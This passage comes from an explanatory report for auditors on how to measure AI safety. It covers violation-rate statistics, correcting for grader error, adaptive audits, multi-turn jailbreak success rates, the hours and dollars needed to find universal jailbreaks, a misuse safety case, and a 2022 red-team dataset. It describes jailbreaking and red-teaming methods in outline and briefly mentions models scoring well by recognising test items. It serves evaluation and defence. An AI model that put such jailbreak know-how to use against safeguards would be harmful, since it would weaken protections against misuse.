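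A severity-weighted rate gives each violating response a weight that rises with its severity, then divides the sum of the weights by the total number of responses. Suppose that, in 1,000 responses each, model C produces 20 mild violations, and model D produces five mild and five severe ones. C's violation rate is 2% and D's is 1%. If a mild violation has a weight of one and a severe violation has a weight of ten, C scores 0.020 and D scores 0.055, so D is worse. If the severe weight is three, the models tie, and if it is two, D scores 0.015 and is better. A company that chose the weights after seeing the results could therefore choose which model came out better, so it should set them before the test. It should also list the raw count for each grade so that readers can try other weights.

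### How much 1,000 clean responses prove

Suppose a model answers 1,000 disallowed prompts without a violation. As with a random sample of records, the 95% upper bound on the true violation rate is about 0.3%, the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)^1,000 equals 5%. For any reasonably large number of prompts *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one violation and about 10.5/*n* with five. To support a claim of fewer than one violation in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 prompts without a violation.

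Splitting the results by harm category leaves less evidence for each category. If the 1,000 prompts cover ten categories equally, finding no violations on self-harm rests on only 100 prompts, and the upper bound is 3%. Near-duplicate prompts also weaken the evidence. If the 1,000 prompts are 100 requests worded ten ways each, and the model treats all ten wordings alike, the test contains only 100 independent results and the bound is again 3%. For intermediate cases, statisticians divide the number of prompts by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of wordings per request and ρ is the correlation between their results. At ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts provide as much evidence as about 180 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.6%.

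The bound also applies only to prompts chosen in the same way as those in the test. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading safety evaluations as scientists read papers, by asking what was measured and which claims the measurement supports. A clean result on English prompts that adults knowingly wrote for a test supports no conclusion about teenagers writing in slang or anyone writing in Tagalog. The test may also exaggerate the risk, since test prompts are often harder than ordinary requests. An auditor needs a sample of real users' prompts to estimate the rate in actual use.

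Models may also have seen the prompts in training. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warns a model can score well by recognising test questions from its training data. In that case, an auditor could not use the 0.3% bound to predict the violation rate on new prompts. To check, the auditor can write new prompts under the same rule and compare the violation rates on the two sets.

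A new model can also appear to improve on an old one by chance. Suppose the old model breaks the policy on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the new one breaks it on 12. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points if the two samples are independent, so the improvement could be due to chance.

If both models answered the same prompts, the item-by-item results may show whether the new model is better. Suppose both models failed on ten of the same prompts. The new model would then have fixed ten other failures and introduced two. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If the models never failed on the same prompt, the new model fixed 20 failures and introduced 12. That is much weaker evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about a fifth of the time between equally good models. The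 published rates are 2% and 1.2% in either case. Ryan reports that Anthropic wants developers to publish statistical uncertainty so that readers can tell real improvements from noise. For a comparison like this one, developers would also have to publish or hand over the individual results.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

These calculations all assume that the grader is right. In large tests the grader is often another language model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of responses. Its accuracy has two measures: sensitivity, the share of real violations it flags, and specificity, the share of acceptable responses it passes.

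If the true violation rate is *p*, the share of responses that the grader flags is

*f* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The first term covers the violations it catches, and the second covers the acceptable responses it flags by mistake. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of 100,000 responses. The formula gives a true violation rate of 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. Of the 3,000 flagged responses, about 1,030 are real violations and 1,970 are false alarms. The grader also misses about 260 violations. A company that published 3% as its violation rate would be reporting more than twice the true rate.

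The estimate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. At 0.97, the grader would flag 3% of responses even if none of them broke the policy, so the estimate falls to zero. At 0.99, the estimate is 2.5%. Lowering the sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 only raises the estimate from 1.3% to 1.7%. When violations are rare, a small error rate on the many acceptable responses produces more flags than the real violations do.

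Someone therefore has to measure the specificity precisely, which takes many human labels. Suppose reviewers check the grader on 750 acceptable responses and find that it passes 98% of them. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so the specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.97 to 0.99. The violation rate could then be anywhere from zero to 2.5%, and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model had a problem.

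The auditor can use the reviewers' time better by giving them a random sample of the flagged responses. If they read 300 of the 3,000 and find that 34% are real violations, the caught violations amount to 1.0% of all responses, give or take 0.2 points. Reviewers then read a random sample of unflagged responses to estimate the misses. In this example, a sample of 1,000 would contain only two or three misses, so that estimate would be rough, but the auditor would no longer need to know the specificity.

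Companies sometimes report a grader's raw agreement with people instead of its sensitivity and specificity. When violations are rare, raw agreement can be high even if the grader misses every violation. Kumari mentions that a model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time on Anthropic's TASTE benchmark. That benchmark concerns the quality of research proposals, so the figure shouldn't be used as an error rate for grading harmful outputs.

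Grader error also varies by category. The small and large safety classifiers described in the previous section found only about 14% of the harmful-advice cases. With a sensitivity of 0.14 and a specificity of 0.98, the denominator of the formula falls to 0.12, and a flagged rate of 3% implies a true rate of 8.3%. A company that applied one pair of error rates to every category would badly underestimate harmful-advice violations.

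A grader's error rate can also differ between the models it tests. According to Kumari, Anthropic notes that model graders may miss harmful information, or favour longer responses or models from their own developer. A grader may also rate a harmful response as safe because it includes a warning. Suppose two models each break the policy in 4% of responses, and the second adds warnings. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.9 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, with a specificity of 0.99 for both, it will flag 4.6% of the first model's responses and 3.4% of the second's. The second model's developer could then advertise about a quarter fewer violations, even though both models break the policy equally often. An auditor should therefore measure the grader's error separately for each model, and be wary when a company grades one of its models with another.

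### When the auditor chooses tests along the way

Because human labels are expensive, auditors want to use them where failures seem likely. An auditor who sees two bad answers to teenagers will probably try more questions from teenagers and stop when the pattern looks clear. This is a sensible way to search, but ordinary significance tests don't allow for it. A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-alarm rate if the auditor fixes the sample size in advance. An auditor who checks the result at ten evenly spaced points, and stops at the first significant one, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. One who never stops checking is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. The auditor also can't report the share of failures as a violation rate, because the search favoured difficult cases.

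*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing the claim that a system reaches a minimum average score in every group of inputs above a certain size. A group that falls short is a "failure mode". The method is "anytime-valid", which means that its limit on false alarms holds whenever the auditor decides to stop.

The auditor makes a series of bets, starting with one unit of imaginary money. Before each response, the auditor picks a group, draws an input from it at random, and bets that the system will do badly. The odds are set so that if every group meets the minimum, no strategy can make money on average. In that case, by Ville's inequality, the chance of the money *ever* reaching 20 units is at most one in 20. If it does reach 20, the auditor can therefore reject the claim that every group meets the minimum,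 with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Suppose a company claims that no sizeable group of self-harm conversations has a violation rate above 5%, and the auditor bets on a rate of 20%. Each violation multiplies the auditor's money by 0.20/0.05, or 4. Each acceptable response multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84. Four violations in 18 responses bring the total to 4^4 × (0.80/0.95)^14, or about 23, which is enough to reject the claim. The auditor can choose each group after seeing all the previous answers.

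The version that did best in the experiments also updates the failure rate that the auditor bets on as results come in. It spreads the money over many possible starting points, in case the auditor takes a while to find the weak group.

Passing a system takes longer than failing one. The auditor first sets a budget, for example 200 responses, within which the search should find a failure mode if there is one. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget runs out, no anytime-valid test is more likely to pass a system that should pass than to pass one by mistake. Once it runs out, the auditor makes a second series of bets, this time that the chosen groups meet the minimum. If the money from these bets reaches 20, the system has passed that auditor's search. The auditor can conclude that no failure mode exists only if the search strategy would eventually find any that did.

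An audit that searches poorly for weaknesses can easily produce a misleading pass. Zhou and colleagues used a set of science questions to simulate systems that did worse on chemistry, and ran each kind of audit 100 times. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 responses. Audits that followed a fixed plan frequently passed the faulty systems. Those passes were mathematically correct for the particular audits that were run, but a reader could take them as proof that the systems were sound.

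In a second experiment, a program audited a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from 81 clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, which would have met a minimum of 83%, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories. The program learned to concentrate on the weak categories, though the researchers hadn't given it the category labels.

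Both experiments measured accuracy, so the method is still untried on harmful outputs, and an auditor would have to adapt it. The researchers searched for groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. If self-harm comes up in one conversation in 1,000, a search of all traffic with that minimum could miss the problem even if the model failed in every such conversation. The auditor should instead treat self-harm conversations as the whole population and search within it for groups where the model does poorly. Grading errors can also cause false alarms. A group with a true violation rate of 4% meets a 5% limit, but the model grader from the earlier example would flag 5.1% of its responses, so the method's guarantee against false alarms would no longer hold. An adaptive audit may need few enough responses for people to grade them all.

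### Single prompts and longer conversations

Many fixed tests are single-turn, meaning they send one prompt and grade one response. Real conversations can continue past the first exchange, and Ryan quotes Anthropic's warning that a model may handle the first message well but "respond inappropriately by the fifth".

The largest comparison of the two kinds of test comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn tests included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations across all the models, and the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. They report attack success rates, the share of attempts that succeeded.

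| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |

For eight of the 15 models, the single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 points. Three Amazon models did better in the longer conversations, including Nova Lite, whose multi-turn rate was 34.74 points below its single-turn rate. Another of the three, Nova 2 Lite, had the lowest multi-turn rate of the 15 models, at 7.89%, despite a relatively high single-turn rate, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). A buyer who went by single-turn results would have preferred Claude Opus 4.5.

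The study doesn't isolate the effect of conversation length, because the single-turn and multi-turn parts used different attacks and counted them differently. The multi-turn part averaged nearly five attacks per conversation. Amazon's results suggest that the two sets of attacks differed in kind as well as in length. The totals also overstate the number of independent results. If the attacks were spread evenly, each model faced about 470 in 97 conversations. GPT-5.4's multi-turn rate would then have a margin of error of about four percentage points if every attack was independent, and about nine if all the attacks in a conversation succeeded or failed together. Even the larger margin is far too small to explain the rise from 2.74%.

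Cisco found a more uniform pattern in an earlier study of eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models' multi-turn rates were two to ten times their single-turn rates. Together the two studies are good evidence that an auditor can't infer multi-turn behaviour from a single-turn rate, though replication by researchers with no commercial interest would strengthen it. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of finished products, so their rates don't measure how ChatGPT or the Claude app responds to users.

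xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn rate of 88.30% with its reasoning mode off. Turning the mode on lowered the rate by 44.83 points in an otherwise identical test. Help Net Security reports that the mode is off by default, and that no public benchmark or model card the researchers reviewed disclosed this kind of variation.

Conley and Chang suggest manually reviewing any model with a gap of more than 15 points between the two rates, and blocking a release if results worsen by three points in any of the areas where single prompts most often succeed. The three-point rule seems crude. In an area with 200 prompts, a success rate near 20% has a margin of error of more than five points, so the rule would block some releases because of noise. It would also allow a model's rate to more than double from 2%.

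In Anthropic's approach, as Kumari describes it, one model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model writes, so the conversation can go differently each time. A scripted conversation is easier to repeat, but its later messages may make no sense after an unexpected reply. Anthropic grades the conversation as a whole and fails the model if any response is inappropriate. One reason is that questions that look harmless separately can together reveal a plan to exploit someone, as in a romance scam.

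Under this rule, the failure rate rises with conversation length. If each response independently has a 1% chance of breaking the policy, about 10% of ten-turn conversations will fail, and about 18% of twenty-turn ones. A company could improve its score by ending the simulated conversations sooner, so the auditor needs to know the maximum number of turns. The auditor also needs to know which model played the user and what instructions it had, since a more persistent simulated user would probably find more failures.

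### What a company must report with a rate

An auditor needs a full description of a test to reperform it. The table gives one for an invented self-harm test that uses the grader from the earlier example.

| Item | Example entry | Problem if it is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 100,000 disallowed and 20,000 allowed requests, drawn at random from a larger pool under a published rule | Nobody knows which users or languages the rate covers |
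| System version | Model version of 1 June, system prompt 14, both classifiers on | The tested system may not be the one users reach |
| Settings | Reasoning on, default randomness, no tools, one turn | A different setting could change the rate by tens of points |
| Tries | One per prompt; failed connections repeated once | The company could have kept the best of several responses |
| Grader | Model, version, instructions and policy version | A change of grader could look like a change in the model |
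| Grader error | Sensitivity 0.80 and specificity 0.98, with the number of human labels behind each | Readers can't correct the flagged rate |
| Result | 3,000 disallowed requests led to flagged responses, for an estimated violation rate of 1.3%; the model refused 1,000 allowed requests, or 5% | Readers can't calculate the uncertainty or see over-refusal |

Raw counts matter because a percentage alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the time in cyber jailbreak tests. That figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points if it came from 200 independent attempts, and about one point if it came from 2,000.

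A company can keep developers from training on the prompts by publishing only the sampling rule, a few examples and a hash of the file, and giving the full file to the auditor. The auditor can use the hash to confirm that the company hasn't swapped any prompts since publishing the hash.

The system version has to include the safeguards. Ryan reports that Anthropic runs some evaluations with standard safeguards disabled to measure how the model behaves by itself. The resulting rate may be useful, but it isn't the rate for the deployed system. If a company claims that a filter reduced violations, the auditor needs results with and without the filter on the same prompts. Kumari reports that Anthropic draws a similar distinction between observing how a model behaves and testing whether an intervention changed its behaviour. Smaller choices also count as settings, including the order of answer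 options and whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. According to Ryan, Anthropic warns that both can change results.

Even if a company fully describes a test run, it may have run the test on several model versions or with several graders and published only the most flattering result. The auditor should ask for a log of every run, including abandoned ones.

An auditor who has the prompts and the grader can also run one company's test on another company's model. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the findings. If a company's model did far better than competitors' models on the company's own test, but not on the competitors' tests, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the company had trained the model to suit its own test.

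Published rates sometimes need correcting. On 6 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73%. According to the change log in the model's system card, a better check for cheating had flagged three more answers, and the company marked them wrong instead of running the test again. It re-verified only the best-scoring single-agent configuration. An outsider can roughly check the arithmetic, since a drop of 0.24 points for three answers implies a test of about 1,250 questions. BrowseComp measures capability, but violation rates need the same kind of log. A company that replaces its grader should regrade the old responses with the new grader, so it needs to keep those responses.

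## Adversarial tests: the effort needed to defeat safeguards

A test with fixed prompts ends when the model has answered each one, but someone who wants help with a fraud or a weapon can keep trying after a refusal. A low violation rate on such a test is therefore weak evidence that safeguards will stop them. In an adversarial test, skilled people or programs play the attacker and try to defeat the safeguards. The results should include the effort required as well as the success rate. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average, which takes less than two hours at one minute per attempt but more than three months at one day per attempt.

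### How the number of tries changes the rate

The attack success rate is the share of deliberate attempts to obtain a harmful output that succeed, given a stated number of tries and a stated rule for what counts as success. Testers often count harmful requests instead of individual tries. For example, a tester who tries 100 harmful requests 50 times each may report the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

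If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A 1% chance per try becomes about 63% over 100 tries and 95% over 300. GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of attempts in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten independent tries would be about 59%.

This formula can mislead when *p* is an average, because requests differ in difficulty. An average of 1% could mean that every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, or that one request in 100 always succeeds and the rest never do. After 100 tries per request, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is about 63% in the first case and 1% in the second. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in tests of older Meta models on 100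 harmful requests under 49 settings. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries varied a lot. An auditor therefore needs the outcome of every try on every request.

### When two rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities that make sense to compare, and measurement validity requires that each rate measure its quantity accurately. They liken a failure of conceptual coherence to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

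One published comparison gave a success rate of 89% for a new attack method, which had 392 responses per request to choose from, and 31% for an older method, which had only one. To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova's group put 160 unaltered requests to one of the Meta models 50 times each. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods, although it used a different grader.

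Unsuitable requests can also make a success rate invalid. That second study reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten requests about political activities. Chouldechova's group judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless.

Grader error can also differ between two systems, as it can in tests with fixed prompts, even when the grader is equally accurate on both. In one of the group's examples, a grader that is right 80% of the time on each system gives success rates of 60% and 46%, although the true rate is 50% for both. Researchers usually can't correct such comparisons afterwards unless they logged the experiment in great detail.

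### Measuring effort in hours and dollars

A jailbreak that works on one request may fail on another. Testers therefore look for universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests in a category, and record how long the search takes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. The resulting attacks had success rates of 98% and 89%, so the rates alone would have shown only a small improvement.

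The roughly 40-fold increase in time comes from a single pair of models, and the two times measure different work. For the first model, the expert found and exploited a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time other people spent discovering it. For the second, the expert had to develop a new attack. If somebody published that attack, the next person might need only minutes to defeat the safeguards, until the company fixed the weakness.

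The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the subject of the request. For one model, AISI's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of request. A company that published only the biological figure would mislead readers about its safeguards against fraud. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. More capable models were barely harder to attack, and AISI attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work companies put into their defences.

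Figures for 2026 are just as uneven. AISI's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. FAR.AI, an AI security research nonprofit, measured the dollar cost of defeating safeguards for a public ranking that it announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

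| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

The $14,200 is a lower bound only for FAR.AI's search method. FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and calls its standard "a floor, not a ceiling", so an expert with a new technique might succeed for less. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is also compatible with OpenAI's finding that the model refused only 59% of attempts in cyber jailbreak tests, because a model can fail on many individual attempts without any single attack working on three quarters of the requests.

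Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by classifiers. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 hours on average. In an earlier exercise, 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

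The 50-hour average covers only the four people who succeeded. If the other 335 each spent ten hours before giving up, the group would have spent 3,550 hours in total, or almost 890 hours per success. The average is useful for describing the effort of a rare expert who persists, and the hours per success for describing how much work a crowd of this kind does for each jailbreak it finds.

The successful attacks also produced poorer answers. Their average scores for detail come to 4.8 across the eight questions, compared with 7.0 for an unguarded model. Part of that gap may be because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed. Anthropic also cautions that the classifiers it planned to deploy might be easier to defeat than the earlier ones used in the challenge, because they were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests.

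Anthropic also ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders $1,500 to $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. For 50 hours of work, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. An unclaimed bounty is good evidence only if enough skilled people are looking and nobody else pays more, so Anthropic planned to monitor the number of active testers and the black market for jailbreaks. The bounty and other red teaming revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic reported that it had fixes for all of them.

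### The UK institute's five steps

An auditor needs a standard to judge whether hours and success rates are good enough. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer, and each should produce something the auditor can examine.

| Step | What the developer produces | What an auditor can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State the requirements | A statement of what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it covers and what it assumes | Whether the developer set the standard before seeing the results |
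| Establish a safeguards plan | A list of safeguards that block harmful behaviour, keep attackers from getting access, or keep the other safeguards effective over time | Whether the deployed system has the listed safeguards |
| Document the evidence | Results of red teaming, fixed-prompt tests and automated attacks, with outsiders gathering or assessing some of the evidence | Whether the results come out again |
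| Plan regular reassessment | A plan for repeating the tests as new jailbreaks appear | Whether the repeat tests took place |
| Decide whether this is sufficient | A written justification that combines the evidence and the plan | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion |

The first step turns a usage policy's rules for customers into requirements for the safeguards. For example, a rule against malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out. For the last step, AISI recommends showing the justification to outside reviewers and sees value in publishing a redacted version.

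*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with what AISI calls a "lightweight" template, which turns the principles into questions for developers to answer during an assessment. An auditor could use a completed template as an index to the evidence, but would still have to examine the test records behind the answers.

Under the steps, the developer decides how much resistance is enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. It recommends that companies report in a standard form how easily attackers can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass, and that they assess each major deployment configuration separately.

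### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

AISI worked on thresholds with outside researchers. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces the result, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one is for an imaginary company whose assistant could help novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. The company has to show that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds less than a set amount of risk.

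Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the model to answer them. For each tester, the company plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. Whenever the real system would have banned a tester's account, the company adds a penalty to their time instead, so that the ban doesn't interrupt their search. A second red team estimates this penalty by measuring how hard it is to get around the identity checks for new accounts.

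A mathematical model then converts time into risk. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the damage from each success (*D*), and how long novices will persist. They also estimate the chance of success after a time *t*, with and without an unguarded version of the assistant. Tests with the safeguards off can inform the estimate for the unguarded version. In a recent AISI example, two OpenAI models broke into a hardened simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

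The yearly risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how persistence varies among novices. The integral is the average chance of success. The assistant's contribution is the risk with the guarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

In this model, safeguards only delay the attacker. If a novice makes *Q* requests a day to an unguarded assistant, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days, which the company estimates from the red team's results. The novice therefore needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success as after *r*/*Q* days with an unguarded assistant.

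Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year and each gives up after 20 weeks. Within that time, 2% succeed without an assistant and 10% succeed with an unguarded one. Within ten weeks, 4% succeed with the unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards doubles the time needed, 20 weeks with the guarded assistant are equivalent to ten with the unguarded one, so 4% succeed. The unguarded assistant would therefore add eight successes a year, and the guarded one would add two. A company with a limit of three added successes a year could release the guarded assistant.

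But if there are really 200 attempts a year, the guarded assistant adds four successes and exceeds the limit. It also adds about four if real attackers evade the safeguards twice as fast as the red team did, assuming that the chance of success rises steadily between weeks 10 and 20.

After release, the red team keeps searching, and the company must respond within a month if the estimated risk is on course to exceed the limit. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, a sudden universal jailbreak made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to cross the limit because novices needed time to benefit. The one-month deadline is arbitrary, and a record of meeting it is stronger evidence than a promise to do so. Anthropic's 2025 report found that when classifiers were trained on variations of attacks from the first half of a red-teaming exercise, the attack success rate on the second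 half fell from 11% to 0.53%, while false alarms on one set of biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

The model makes six assumptions:

- Only people who spend at least two weeks can succeed.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- The attempts are independent.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded assistant.
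- They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but argue that a company can make all of them conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. That seems difficult for at least two of them. Attempts aren't independent if one attacker shares a jailbreak with others, which is why the red team has to keep looking for published jailbreaks. An assistant that makes success more likely may also attract people who would otherwise never have tried, but the risk model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant.

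The weakest part of the argument is probably the estimates of attempts, damage and persistence, which red teaming can't check. The example cites only expert assessment to support its claim that they are conservative. An error in the number of attempts or the damage changes the final risk in proportion, however carefully the company measured its safeguards. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but consider an uncertain model generally more helpful than none. Anthropic's report, published the same month, instead held that confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk were not yet feasible. An auditor could reasonably use the model to find which inputs would change the decision, without certifying the risk figure itself.

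The method also works poorly for harms that need only a few requests, because the company has no time to respond. It doesn't suit most conversations about self-harm either, because a person in crisis usually isn't trying to defeat the safeguards. For those conversations, the violation rate on ordinary messages is more informative than the number of hours an expert needs to get past the safeguards.

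### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack shows that certain people, with certain access, didn't defeat one version of the safeguards in the time they had. Anthropic's testers spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, an average of about seven hours each. Nobody in the later challenge succeeded in under 33 hours, though they faced different classifiers. Perhaps few testers in the earlier exercise worked long enough to succeed, and 60 people working 50 hours each could have produced a different result from the same total. The success rules also differed, since the earlier exercise required answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions, while the later one had a pass mark for each question. An auditor therefore needs to know the success rule and how many hours each person worked.

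Hours of testing are a poor measure of effort without a record of the testers' skill. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks, and 385 with 500 expert-guided attacks. The record should cover each tester's experience with safeguards in general and with the tested system. It should also include the computing power used and the number of queries, because attackers can automate part of the work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

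Access includes everything the testers could see and use, such as descriptions of the safeguards, other AI models, a cash budget and published jailbreaks. If real attackers will have more access than the testers had, the test overstates the effort required. The auditor also has to know which safeguards were on and whether the company could ban the testers' accounts.

A tester with shares in the company has a reason not to find a problem that would delay a release, and a tester on a flat wage may get bored. In the example safety case, the company pays contractors a wage plus a bonus for successful attacks, gives them no shares, and drops those who do much worse than the others. An auditor can check such terms in the contracts.

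The stopping rule determines when the test ends, and a company can abuse it. Suppose testers have a 30% chance of finding a jailbreak in any week. If the company makes a useless fix after each jailbreak and tests again until a week passes without one, it will have a clean week within three weeks about 97% of the time. If it then reports only that week, readers will think the fixes worked. The company should record the planned length of the test before it begins, along with every later extension or restart.

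The log should contain failed attempts, including those by people who gave up. Without them, an auditor can't calculate a success rate or the total effort per success. The auditor can also regrade a sample of them to look for successes the grader missed, and check whether testers were getting closer when they stopped. If each attempt has a timestamp, the auditor can compare the log with the hours the company claims.

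## Internal red-team datasets as audit evidence

A company's red-team dataset is a collection of logs from adversarial tests. An auditor can use it to find out which failures the company knew about and what it did about them. Anthropic released one in 2022, with enough documentation to show how far such records can support a safety claim.

### The dataset Anthropic released in 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on an AI assistant. From November 2021 to June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States tried to make the assistant say harmful things. The assistant ran on twelve different models at different times, in three sizes and four types, and the workers didn't know which one they were using. One type was a plain language model. Another had a long prompt with examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.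 The other two types used a separate model that scored responses for harmlessness. In rejection sampling, the system generated 16 responses and showed the worker only the two with the best scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant was trained to produce responses that scored well.

Each worker wrote a plan of attack and then held a conversation with the model, usually of one to four turns. At every turn, the worker saw two responses and chose the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Workers reported success about 35% of the time. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

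Every record contains the transcript, the worker's plan and rating, automated harmlessness scores for the transcript and the plan, an anonymous worker number, the recruitment platform, and the model's size and type. A random sample of 1,000 attacks on two of the 12 models also has harm tags. Three reviewers read each attack in the sample and could choose up to two of 20 tags. Discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying and non-violent unethical behaviour came up most often, while self-harm and child abuse were less common. Reviewers also chose "Other" so often that Ganguli and colleagues doubted any fixed list would be comprehensive.

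The reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.32 for the attacker and the three reviewers on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. An auditable dataset should therefore keep every rater's verdict.

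Ganguli and colleagues gave reasons for and against publishing their red-team data. In favour, they argued that it could help others build safety classifiers and automated attacks for testing, that openness was a good norm, and that few groups could afford to collect so much, since the crowdworkers alone had cost at least $60,000. Against publication, they noted that someone could use the data to train a harmful model or attack deployed systems, that reading it could upset people, and that personal information might remain in it. They also admitted that critics could pick out nasty examples and cause bad press. They consulted academics and people at three other companies, but would have preferred to decide in a neutral forum.

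Anthropic filtered out possible personal information before releasing the data. The paper counts 324 workers, but the worker numbers in the released data run from 0 to 318, enough for only 319. The difference may have an innocent cause, such as the filter, but an auditor would ask for a list of everything the company removed.

### What developers have disclosed since

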